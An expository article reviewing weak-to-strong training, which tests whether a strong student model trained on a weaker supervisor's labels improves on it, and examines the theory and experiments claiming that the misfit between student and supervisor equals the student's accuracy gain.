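# Does student–supervisor misfit predict the accuracy gain in weak-to-strong training?

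## The weak-to-strong experiment and the two quantities compared

In weak-to-strong training, a machine learning method, a more capable model (the strong student) learns a task from the answers of a less capable one (the weak supervisor). The supervisor's predictions, called weak labels, replace the correct answers during training. The student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. In 2024, three theorists proposed that the misfit, which measures how far the student's answers still differ from the weak labels after training, gives the size of this improvement. Experiments can test this because both quantities are easy to measure when the correct answers are available.

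Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised the experiment at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than they are. Developers steer language models largely by training them on human judgements of their outputs, which works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Most reviewers could not judge a million lines of complicated code, for example. The experiment puts a small model in the human's place, so researchers can study the gap in ability using any pair of models and check the results against the right answers afterwards. Burns and colleagues noted that future models may copy human mistakes more readily than a large model copies a small one's, because they will have learned a great deal about how people think and write. This limitation matters for misfit, which is lower when a student copies its supervisor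 more closely.

### The procedure

1. Train a small pretrained model on true labels, using one half of the training data. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the supervisor on the other half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
3. Train a larger pretrained model on that second half, with the weak labels as its only guide to the task. This model is the strong student.
4. Test both models against true labels, on data that neither has trained on.

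The first two steps use separate halves of the data because the supervisor may have memorised the true labels in its own training data, and would then pass them on to the student. Burns and colleagues also kept related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. Most of their tasks came from 22 public language datasets, each converted to a yes-or-no question and balanced so that guessing scores 50 percent. The weak labels for these tasks were soft, meaning that the supervisor gave the student a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes", instead of a yes-or-no answer.

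They also trained a copy of the strong model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a measure of what the student could do with good supervision. The performance gap recovered is the student's improvement over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's improvement over the supervisor. For example, if the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered roughly that fraction on the language tasks under a supervisor of GPT-2's level. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

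The design is still in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a student with 4 billion, again training the two on separate splits and testing on held-out data. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a chat-preference task and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap, while a team of AI agents recovered 97 percent in five days.

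### What the student is allowed to change

A pretrained model turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. A small final layer, the head, turns the representation into an answer. The head is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of those numbers. In classification, a function then converts the sum into a probability.

Experimenters can train the student in two ways. They can freeze its representation and train only the weights of the head, or they can adjust every parameter, which changes the representation too. Burns and colleagues used the second method, full fine-tuning, in their main experiments. On a subset of their language tasks, heads trained with true labels on the frozen final layer averaged 72 percent accuracy, while full fine-tuning with true labels averaged 82 percent. The strong ceiling therefore depends on the training method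 as well as the model.

The theory of misfit started from a simpler case than the experiment that prompted it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), which gave misfit its name in this setting, analysed a student that has a frozen representation and predicts a number. Because the theory and the experiment concern different kinds of student, evidence from one does not automatically carry over to the other.

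### Measuring error

Training needs a loss, a number that is small when the model's output is close to its label. For numerical targets the usual choice is the squared loss, the square of the difference between output and label. For yes-or-no questions it is the cross-entropy. If the label gives "yes" the probability $p$ and the model gives it $q$, the cross-entropy is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

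With a true label, $p$ is 0 or 1, and the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1.

With soft labels, a student that copies a weak label of 0.7 exactly still has a cross-entropy of 0.61, because the label itself is uncertain. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) uses the standard remedy of subtracting this unavoidable part, the entropy of the label. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the natural measure of misfit in classification because it is zero exactly when the two probabilities match. Its value depends, however, on which model's output comes first in the formula.

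### Misfit, disagreement rate and gain

Take a test set of $n$ items. For item $i$, let $y_i$ be the true label, $w_i$ the supervisor's output and $s_i$ the student's output. Under the squared loss,

$$\text{misfit}=\frac1n\sum_i (s_i-w_i)^2,$$

$$\text{gain}=\frac1n\sum_i (w_i-y_i)^2-\frac1n\sum_i (s_i-y_i)^2.$$

The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, so it is positive when the student has improved on its supervisor. In classification, measuring error by cross-entropy gives a loss gain, and measuring it by the share of wrong answers gives an accuracy gain. The two can differ. Charikar and colleagues use "gain in accuracy" to mean a fall in squared error, which can be confusing.

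The disagreement rate, a cruder measure than the misfit, is the share of test items on which student and supervisor choose different classes. Burns and colleagues reported its complement, agreement. The two measurements can differ, although Mulgund and Pabbaraju treat misfit and disagreement as one notion. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.9, the item adds to the misfit but not to the disagreement rate. If the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, the item counts as a full disagreement but adds almost nothing to the misfit.

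| Quantity | What one needs to compute it | True labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | outputs of student and supervisor on the same inputs | no |
| Disagreement rate | classes chosen by student and supervisor on the same inputs | no |
| Gain | outputs of both models and the right answers | yes |

The last column shows why a link between misfit and gain would be useful. In the situation the experiment imitates, nobody has trustworthy labels. The overseers would still have both sets of outputs, so if misfit reliably predicted the gain, they could tell how much the student had improved on their own judgement without knowing any right answers.

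Such a link cannot come for free, and a little algebra shows why. Expanding the squares in the gain gives

$$\text{gain}=\frac1n\sum_i (w_i^2-s_i^2)-\frac2n\sum_i y_i(w_i-s_i).$$

Anyone with the two models can compute the first part, but the second contains the true labels, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to compute it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a more general version of this formula for several supervisors at once, and gives an example in which the second part determines whether the gain is positive or negative. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be three independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor outputs $2u+z+v$. The student's representation contains $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so the closest it can get to the supervisor is $2u+z$, and its misfit is the average of $v^2$, which is 1. If the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, the supervisor's error is 3.25, the student's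 is 4.25, and the gain is −1, because the student dropped $v$, the only term the supervisor had right. If the truth is instead $-\tfrac12u-v$, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25 and the gain is 3. The inputs, the supervisor, the student and the misfit are the same in both cases. Predicting the gain from the misfit therefore requires an assumption about how the truth relates to what the student can represent.

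### Why the misfit needs fresh data

The student's final training loss can be a very poor estimate of the misfit, even though both compare the student with the weak labels. A large model can memorise its training labels, including the errors, and still differ from the supervisor on new inputs.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) work through a numerical example in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The true label $y$ is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The supervisor's representation contains a noisy version of $y$. At one noise level, the supervisor learns to output $0.6y$ plus an independent error of variance 0.24, which gives it a mean squared error of 0.4. The student's representation contains $y$ and a very large number of coordinates that hold only noise. During training, the student uses those noise coordinates to fit the weak labels, and its training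 loss falls to nearly zero. On a new input, the memorised combination of noise contributes almost nothing, so the student outputs about $0.6y$ and its mean squared error is 0.16.

The gain is therefore 0.24. On new inputs, the student and supervisor differ by exactly the independent error that the student did not carry over, so the misfit is also 0.24 and predicts the gain perfectly. Judging by the training loss, which is nearly zero, the student would have seemed to be a copy of its supervisor and to have gained nothing.

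Comparing the student and supervisor on fresh data requires only new inputs and a run of both models. Burns and colleagues saved the supervisor's predictions on the test set for this kind of comparison. In their synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues drew a new sample of 2,000 points to estimate the two errors and the misfit.

### The claim, and why it is odd

Charikar and colleagues state as a rule of thumb that the gain approximately equals the misfit. On a plot of gain against misfit for many students, the points should therefore lie near the diagonal. This claim is much stronger than a correlation because it fixes the slope at one and the intercept at zero, so a single student is enough to contradict it.

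The claim is also strange because the student trains by reducing its loss on the weak labels, which lowers the misfit that is supposed to measure success. If training reduced the misfit to zero, the student would give the supervisor's answer to everything and the gain would be zero. Burns and colleagues reasoned that plain training on weak labels should end in this perfect imitation if data were unlimited.

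The claim concerns the misfit that remains after the student has fitted the weak labels as well as it can, and theorists have proposed several reasons why some should remain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists a difference in what the two models can represent, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, and training that stops early. It adds a shortage of weakly labelled examples, which can prevent the student from reproducing the supervisor's function exactly. Early stopping has this effect in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), where the student learns the components of the supervisor's function that are no more complicated than the target, but little of the rest. The rest is error in that case, so the student does better by not learning it.

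The definition of misfit doesn't guarantee that the part of the weak labels the student fails to fit is error. A student that answered at random would have a large misfit and a negative gain, and so would a student too limited to learn what its supervisor knows. The theorem behind the rule of thumb excludes both cases by assuming that the student has found the best available fit to the weak labels and that its representation can express the truth. Under these assumptions, and another about the shape of the set of functions the student chooses from, the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

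## Why the gain should equal the misfit

The link between gain and misfit begins with an identity that requires no assumptions. Let $f$ be the target, the function that gives every input its true label, with $w$ and $s$ again the supervisor's and the student's outputs. The supervisor's deviation from the truth is the sum of two parts:

$$w-f=(w-s)+(s-f).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over inputs, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average, gives

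$$\mathbb{E}[(w-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(w-s)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-f)].$$

The left side is the supervisor's error. On the right are the misfit, the student's error and a leftover product. Moving the student's error to the left, and reversing the sign of both factors in the product, gives

$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}+2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-w)].$$

The last part is the cross term. The identity holds for any three functions, so it holds regardless of how the student was trained, and it is exact on a finite test set. Under the squared loss, gain and misfit can therefore differ only by the cross term, and the remaining theoretical question is when that term is zero or positive.

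In the cross term, $s-w$ is the student's move away from the weak label, and $f-s$ is the move it would still need to make to reach the truth. Suppose that on one input the weak label is 2 and the true value is 0. A student that outputs 1 has moved part of the way towards the truth, so its misfit is 1, the cross term is 2 and the gain is 3. A student that outputs 3 also has a misfit of 1, but it has moved the wrong way, so the cross term is −6 and the gain is −5. Overshooting the truth also makes the cross term negative. An output of −1 has a misfit of 9, a cross term of −6 and a gain of only 3. In the coin-flip example from Li and Cai, the same misfit of 1 went with gains of −1 and 3 because the cross terms were −2 and 2.

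### The theorem

The student's class is the set of functions it can compute by changing the head on its frozen representation. Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues has three conditions:

- The student is the true minimiser. No other function in its class has a smaller average squared difference from the weak labels, measured over the whole population of inputs and not just the training sample.
- The class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.
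- The target is realizable, meaning that some head in the class computes it exactly from the student's representation.

Under these conditions the cross term cannot be negative, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]\le\mathbb{E}[(w-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2].$$

If a student meets the conditions, its gain is at least as large as its misfit. Misfit is never negative, so the student cannot do worse than its supervisor.

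The theorem puts no condition on the supervisor, which may have any representation, any head and any pattern of mistakes. It also doesn't depend on how many parameters either model has. In this theory, the student is "strong" only in the sense that its representation can express the target.

### The projection argument

The proof compares the student with a function slightly closer to the truth.

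1. Averaging two heads also averages their outputs, so the functions available to the student form a convex class. The target belongs to this class by assumption. The supervisor's function usually does not.
2. The student $s$ is the member of the class closest to $w$. Mathematicians call it the projection of $w$ onto the class.
3. Pick a fraction $t$ between 0 and 1 and move the student that fraction of the way to the target: $m_t=s+t(f-s)$. This is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so it belongs to the class too.
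4. Because $s$ is the closest member, $m_t$ cannot be any closer to $w$. Expanding its squared distance from $w$ gives
$$\text{misfit}+2t\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-w)]+t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]\ge\text{misfit}.$$
5. Subtract the misfit from both sides and divide by $t$:
$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-w)]+t\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]\ge 0.$$
This holds for every $t$, however small. As $t$ goes to zero the second part vanishes, which leaves the cross term, and it cannot be negative.

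If the cross term were negative, moving the student slightly towards the true function would also bring it closer to the weak labels. But a student at the minimum is already as close to the weak labels as it can get, so the cross term can't be negative. The argument holds even though training never uses a true label, because it only requires that the true function be one the student could have learned.

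In the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, Hazan (2019) calls the underlying result the Pythagorean theorem for projections. The supervisor, the student and the target form the corners of a triangle. The projection makes the angle at the student at least a right angle, so the square of the longest side (the supervisor's error) is at least the sum of the squares of the other two (the misfit and the student's error).

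Charikar and colleagues conclude that under realizability any misfit is "in the correct direction", which is true on average but not necessarily on each input. Suppose a student must give the same output on two inputs, the target is 0 on both, and the weak labels are 0 and 2. The student fits the weak labels best by outputting 1 on both, which makes it wrong on the first input, where its supervisor was right. The supervisor's total squared error is 4 and the student's is 2, so the gain is 2, which equals the misfit.

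### From an inequality to an equality

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the gain, but Charikar and colleagues found in their experiments that the gain was "more or less exactly the misfit". This is because they trained an unrestricted linear head. Its weights can take any values, so the student's class is a subspace, meaning that it contains all sums and multiples of its members. The class therefore also contains $s-t(f-s)$, which shifts the student directly away from the target instead of towards it. Repeating the argument with this function shows that the cross term cannot be positive. It cannot be negative either, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

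The two factors $f-s$ and $s-w$ are then orthogonal, so their product averages to zero. The same holds in ordinary least-squares regression, where the residuals are orthogonal to every combination of the predictors. Here the weak labels are the data, the student's features are the predictors, and the misfit is the mean squared residual.

Li and Cai describe this case by splitting the supervisor's error $w-f$ into a part that the student's representation can express and an orthogonal part that it cannot. If the target is realizable, a least-squares student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. The student's error is then the mean square of the first part, and the misfit and the gain both equal the mean square of the second.

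An example with three inputs shows the split. The student can output anything on the first two inputs but must output 0 on the third.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak label | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Student | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The student matches the weak labels on the first two inputs but must output 0 on the third. Measured as a sum of squares, the supervisor's error is $0+1+4=5$ and the student's is $0+1+0=1$, so the gain is 4. The misfit is also 4, all from the third input. The cross term is zero because the student's remaining error is on the second input and its disagreement with the supervisor is on the third.

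The student copied the supervisor's mistake on the second input, so that mistake does not affect the misfit. If the weak label there were −10 instead of 0 and the student still copied it, the supervisor's error would be 125 and the student's 121, while gain and misfit would both still be 4. Misfit measures how much the student has improved on its supervisor, so a student with a large misfit can still be very inaccurate.

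The supervisor's error doesn't determine the gain either. A supervisor that outputs 2, 3 and 1 on the three inputs also has an error of 5, but most of it is on the second input, where the student can copy it. The student's error is then 4, and the gain and the misfit are both 1. Li and Cai prove that for a realizable target the gain can lie anywhere between zero and the supervisor's whole error, depending on how much of that error the student can express.

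### When the gain exceeds the misfit

The gain can exceed the misfit when a convex class has a boundary. Suppose a student can output only a constant no larger than 1, the target is 0 and the weak label is 3. The student outputs 1, the closest it can get to 3. The supervisor's error is 9 and the student's is 1, so the gain is 8, but the misfit is only $(1-3)^2=4$. The difference is the cross term, $2(0-1)(1-3)=4$.

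All three conditions hold here, but the student is at the edge of its class. It can move towards the target but not away from it, so only half of the equality argument applies. The gain can exceed the misfit by any amount. For example, with a target of −5, the misfit is still 4 but the gain is 28. A head whose weights are capped in size also has a convex class with an edge. On a plot of gain against misfit, the theory predicts points on or above the diagonal for such heads and on the diagonal for unrestricted linear heads.

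### What happens when a condition fails

*The true minimiser.* Many training methods deliberately stop short of the best fit. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty that shrinks the head's weights towards zero. Li and Cai give a simple case in which the student always outputs half of the weak label, although its class contains every constant. If the target and the weak label are both 1, the student outputs 0.5. Its misfit is 0.25 and its gain is −0.25, because the weak label was already correct and the student's output is not. If the weak label is 2, the student outputs 1, which is correct because the shrinkage cancels the supervisor's error. Li and Cai prove that, among linear learners, only least-squares fitting to a subspace prevents the student's own bias from interacting with the supervisor's errors in this way for every target and every supervisor.

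Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to students that come close enough to the minimum, and also to cross-entropy, provided that the student's output is the first argument of the KL divergence. For the squared loss, the projection argument limits how far the gain can fall below the misfit when the student doesn't quite reach the minimum. If the student's loss on the weak labels is above the minimum by $\eta$, and its error on true labels is $r$, with $\eta$ no larger than $r$, the shortfall is at most $2\sqrt{\eta r}$. With an excess loss of 0.01 and an error of 1, the shortfall can be as large as 0.2, so the gain may be noticeably smaller than the misfit even when the student looks almost fully trained.

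The proof requires the student's class to be convex. Suppose a student can output only 0 or 4, the target is 0 and the weak label is 3. The student outputs 4 because it is closer to the label. This minimises the misfit, and the class contains the target, but the student's squared error is 16 and the supervisor's is 9. The misfit is 1 and the gain is −7. The proof fails at its third step, because a small move from 4 towards 0 would leave the class. Linear heads that predict numbers have a convex class, but linear heads followed by a function that turns the sum into a probability generally do not.

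*Realizability.* If the target is outside the class, moving towards it may also take the student out of the class, and the cross term can have either sign. The coin-flip example with a gain of −1 is a failure of this kind.

*Enough data.* Theorem 1 assumes that the student has fitted the weak labels over the whole population. A real student has a finite sample, and its representation rarely expresses the target perfectly. In Theorem 2, Charikar and colleagues allow for both. Let $\varepsilon$ be the representation floor, the error that remains when the best possible head is trained on true labels. Let $n$ be the number of weakly labelled examples and $C$ a measure of the complexity of the student's class. If all the functions involved have bounded outputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

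$$\text{gain}\ge\text{misfit}-O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})-O\!\left(\left(\tfrac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4}\right)-O\!\left(\left(\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}\right).$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times this". The allowances shrink slowly. Halving the two sampling terms requires sixteen times as many examples, and reducing $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ tenfold requires lowering the representation floor a hundredfold. The fourth roots arise because a finite sample can leave the student's loss above the minimum by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the effect of this excess on the gain grows with its square root. Charikar and colleagues do not give the constants, so an experimenter cannot use the formula to calculate how far below the diagonal a particular student may fall. But the permitted shortfall disappears as the representation improves and the sample grows.

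### Students that can copy their supervisor

A student can meet every condition and still gain nothing. If its class contains the supervisor's function, that function is the closest fit to the weak labels, so the student copies the supervisor exactly and both the misfit and the gain are zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that their theorem allows any supervisor, including one like this, so it cannot guarantee a gain in every case. A positive misfit requires a student whose representation can express the target but not all of the supervisor's mistakes. Adding features to the representation helps it express the target, but can also let it express more of those mistakes.

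More training on the weak labels can harm a student flexible enough to copy them. Suppose the student starts at the true value of 0 and training pulls it towards a weak label of 2. Halfway there, its misfit is 1 and its gain is 3. When it reaches the weak label, both are zero. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline when the student was much more capable than the supervisor. Accuracy on true labels fell during training, even before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment increased the recovered share of the performance gap by 15 percent, but finding that moment required true labels.

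Why, then, should a large student not simply end up as a copy? Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that the projection theory leaves this unexplained, along with the benefit of making the student larger. Their alternative requires neither convexity nor realizability, but it concerns the average over many training runs. They treat the supervisor and the student as random results of training. For any given student, let $\bar w$ be the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. The student's remaining error $f-s$ is the same whichever of them did, so averaging over them turns the cross term into

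$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-\bar w)].$$

If the student matches $\bar w$, this is zero, and the average gain equals the average misfit. Otherwise, the average gain can fall below the average misfit by at most twice the product of the student's root-mean-square distances to the target and to $\bar w$.

Xu and colleagues show that a very large student can approach this ideal. In their example, the supervisor is a linear function of $d$ inputs whose weights vary randomly, with variance $B$, around a fixed average. The student has a very wide layer of random features and a ridge-trained head, and it receives $n$ weak labels, where $n$ is less than $d$. As the models and the sample grow, with the student growing much faster than the supervisor, the average misfit approaches $B(1-n/d)$ and the permitted shortfall approaches zero. With $B=1$ and $n=0.4d$, the average misfit and the average gain both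 approach 0.6. The example favours the student because the fixed average contributes almost nothing to the supervisor's outputs when $d$ is large, so nearly everything the student fails to reproduce is noise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that $\bar w$ is generally impossible to compute in practice, so an experimenter with one supervisor and one student cannot check directly whether the condition holds.

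## Regression tests with heads on frozen representations

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on three kinds of regression task: synthetic functions, properties of molecules, and scores for essays and reviews. They plotted gain against misfit for each and concluded that the two largely agree. They also published tables of errors for the molecules, which show that the average gain is smaller than the average misfit for every supervisor. The difference is small on one dataset and large on the other two.

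### Synthetic tasks

The synthetic experiments begin with a known truth. A neural network with five layers and random weights turns each input, a list of 8 numbers, into a representation of 16 numbers. Each task is a random linear function of those 16 numbers. Because the experimenters built the representation that generates the labels, they could control how closely the student's representation matched it. They used three settings:

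- In the realizable setting, the student has the true representation. The supervisor is a two-layer network that learned its representation from 10 practice tasks with 2,000 examples each.
- In the pretrained setting, both models learned their representations from practice tasks of this kind. The student has eight layers and the supervisor has two.
- In the perturbed setting, both models are noisy copies of the true network. The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the supervisor.

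Charikar and colleagues then froze the representations and drew 100 new tasks. They followed the usual procedure for each task, training the supervisor's head on 2,000 true labels and the student's on 2,000 weak labels. When they plotted gain against misfit, the 100 points in each of the three settings lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal.

The realizable setting is a weak test of the theory. With about 16 weights and 2,000 labels, the student's head should come very close to the best possible fit, so the gain is almost guaranteed to equal the misfit, and the plot mainly confirms that the training worked. The other two settings are more informative because the student's representation only approximates the true one. The theory therefore allows the gain to fall below the misfit in these settings, but it hardly did.

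The 100 points in each plot all come from the same pair of representations, and Charikar and colleagues used a single random seed for all their synthetic experiments, so the points are less independent than they look. The scale of a task's target also affects both the misfit and the gain. If one target is twice another, least-squares heads will double their outputs, and the misfit and the gain will both be four times as large. Almost any pair of models in which the student usually improves would therefore produce an upward trend, so the real evidence for the theory is that the slope was close to one.

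### Heads with a curved output

Charikar and colleagues also deliberately broke one of the theorem's conditions. In the pretrained setting, they passed the head's weighted sum through a nonlinear function, so the student's class was no longer convex and the theorem didn't apply. They tried tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1; the sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range 0 to 1; and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The gain still tracked the misfit closely in all three cases, and they suggest that their result may hold more generally.

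It cannot hold for every non-convex class, because the earlier student that could output only 0 or 4 had a misfit of 1 and a gain of −7. That student had no way to change its output slightly, whereas a head followed by a smooth curve can. This difference probably explains the result. Write the student's output as $s=\varphi(a_s)$, where $a_s$ is the head's weighted sum and $\varphi$ is the curve, and suppose that some other head computes the target as $f=\varphi(a_f)$. When the student has reached its best fit to the weak labels, no small change in the head's weights can lower the loss. One such change moves $a_s$ slightly towards $a_f$. Since this cannot lower the loss, and neither can the opposite change,

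$$\mathbb{E}[(s-w)\,\varphi'(a_s)\,(a_f-a_s)]=0,$$

where $\varphi'$ is the slope of the curve. If $\varphi$ were a straight line, $\varphi'(a_s)(a_f-a_s)$ would equal $f-s$, and the equation would mean that the cross term is zero. For a smooth curve the two differ by an amount that shrinks with the square of the distance between $a_s$ and $a_f$. The cross term is therefore close to zero when the student is already nearly right. With ReLU, the two are identical on every input where $a_s$ and $a_f$ have the same sign.

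A student far from the truth lacks this protection, so the three runs are stronger evidence about students with good representations than about non-convex classes in general.

### Molecules and text

For the molecular tasks, the student was MolBERT, a language model that reads molecules written as strings of text. It has 12 layers and a representation of 768 numbers, and its developers pretrained it for 100 passes through the GuacaMol collection of molecules. The supervisors were smaller models of the same general type, with two layers and representations of between 8 and 96 numbers. Charikar and colleagues pretrained them for only two passes through the same collection, then trained linear heads on three datasets. ESOL records how well molecules dissolve in water, FreeSolv the energy change when they do, and Lipop how readily they dissolve in fat compared with water. Each dataset came with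 three splits into training and test molecules, so each supervisor contributed three points to a plot.

The text experiments followed the same procedure. In the first, the models scored essays by school pupils learning English. Teachers' rubrics covered cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions, each scored from 1 to 5 and treated as a separate regression task. The student was BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. The supervisors were miniature versions of BERT with two to eight layers and representations of 128 to 768 numbers, so the largest was fairly close to the student in size.

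In the second text experiment, the models rated French reviews of public services on a scale from 0 to 4. The student was the large version of CamemBERT, a French language model with 335 million parameters. Five of the eight supervisors were smaller CamemBERT models that differed mainly in their pretraining text, and the other three belonged to another French family, FlauBERT. This variation is useful because a supervisor's weakness comes partly from different pretraining and not only from its small size.

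Charikar and colleagues report that the text plots "largely follow the same trend" as the others. They published no table of errors for these tasks, so readers can judge the trend only from the plots. The molecular tasks allow a closer check.

### What the molecular tables show

For each molecular dataset, Charikar and colleagues list the supervisor's error minus the misfit, next to the student's true error. If the gain equalled the misfit, these two numbers would be the same, so the first can serve as a prediction of the second. The difference between them shows how far the gain fell short:

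$$\text{student's error}-(\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit})=\text{misfit}-\text{gain}.$$

The table below gives both numbers for every supervisor, averaged over the three divisions of the data and rounded to two decimals. "Predicted" means the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

| Supervisor's width | Lipop predicted | Lipop actual | ESOL predicted | ESOL actual | FreeSolv predicted | FreeSolv actual |
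|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | −0.25 | 1.52 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | −0.30 | 1.66 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 6.76 | 10.45 |

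The actual error is higher than the predicted error in all 24 comparisons, so the average gain is always smaller than the average misfit. Theorem 1 rules this out when its conditions hold. Random scatter around the diagonal would have put roughly half of the comparisons on each side.

The shortfall, misfit minus gain, varies widely. Calculated from the table averages, it is 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL, and 0.09 to 6.5 on FreeSolv. The three properties have different scales, so the shortfall is easier to compare as a share of the student's actual error. That share is 3 to 16 percent on Lipop and 70 to 164 percent on ESOL. On FreeSolv it ranges from 1 percent, for the supervisor of width 24, to 103 percent, for the supervisor of width 32.

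Five of the predicted errors are negative, four on ESOL and one on FreeSolv, which is impossible for a squared error. A prediction is negative when the misfit is larger than the supervisor's error, which is the most that even a perfect student could gain. Charikar and colleagues noticed the negative values and took them as a sign that the error terms in Theorem 2, which allow for an imperfect representation and a limited sample, are not negligible here.

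The predictions vary between the three divisions of the data. On ESOL, the prediction for width 64 is −0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.80, so it was probably positive on at least one division. The prediction for width 96 is −0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so it failed more clearly. FreeSolv is the noisiest dataset. Its prediction for width 24 is nearly perfect on average but has a standard deviation of 4.9, so the close match may be partly luck.

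A plot can look good despite a large shortfall if the misfit is much larger. For the ESOL supervisor of width 96, the shortfall is 2.28. The gain would be within 10 percent of the misfit only if the misfit were about 23 or more, and the supervisor's error would then have to be roughly 16 times the student's. The tables give only the difference between the supervisor's error and the misfit, so they don't show how close either came to such values. They do show that the misfit was a poor guide to the students' accuracy on ESOL and a fairly good one on Lipop.

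### Choosing among supervisors

Charikar and colleagues also drew a practical rule from the theorem for a developer who has trained a separate copy of the strong model on each of several weak supervisors' labels. The developer keeps the student with the lowest predicted error, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The rule can work even when the predictions are too low. If misfit overstated the gain by the same amount for every supervisor, the predictions would still be in the right order. The rule fails when the shortfall varies more than the predictions do. On Lipop, the predictions have a range of 0.30 and the shortfalls a range of 0.14. On ESOL, the shortfalls vary more, with a range of 2.3 against 1.4 for the predictions. On FreeSolv, the two ranges are similar, at 6.4 and 6.9.

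The rankings are consistent with this. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual errors, calculated from the published averages. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table also gives the result of a much simpler method, ranking the supervisors from widest to narrowest.

| Dataset | Rank correlation, predicted error | Rank correlation, width alone | Place of the rule's choice among the 8 students |
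|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1st |
| ESOL | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1st |
| FreeSolv | 0.57 | 0.93 | 4th |

The rule picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picked a student with an error of 5.00, which is worse than the best student's 3.84 but better than the average of 6.51 across all eight. Charikar and colleagues describe the rule as working quite well, and its choices support that description. The complete rankings are less convincing, because a random ranking of eight supervisors would reach a correlation of 0.64 about one time in twenty, and 0.57 a little more often.

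Width alone did better than the rule on two of the three datasets, and it needs neither labels nor a trained student. Always choosing the widest supervisor would have given the best student on Lipop and ESOL and the third best on FreeSolv. On ESOL, the rule ranked the width-12 supervisor above the width-24 supervisor, although the width-12 supervisor's student had more than twice the error. Width is a good guide here because the supervisors had the same depth and the same short pretraining, so the wider ones were generally better. It would be less useful if the supervisors also differed in length of pretraining. Xue and colleagues trained MolBERT on labels from 150 small models that differed in both ways, and some supervisors of width 64 produced better students than others of width 128, probably because they had trained for longer.

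Another obvious alternative is to choose the most accurate supervisor. The molecular tables don't list the supervisors' errors separately, so they don't allow this comparison. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when its errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. They leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

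### Why the rule needs true labels

A more basic limitation than noisy rankings is that calculating the supervisor's error requires true labels. A developer who has those labels can use them to test the students directly, as Charikar and colleagues did in the last column of each of their tables. The direct test doesn't depend on realizability or convexity, and it cannot return a negative error.

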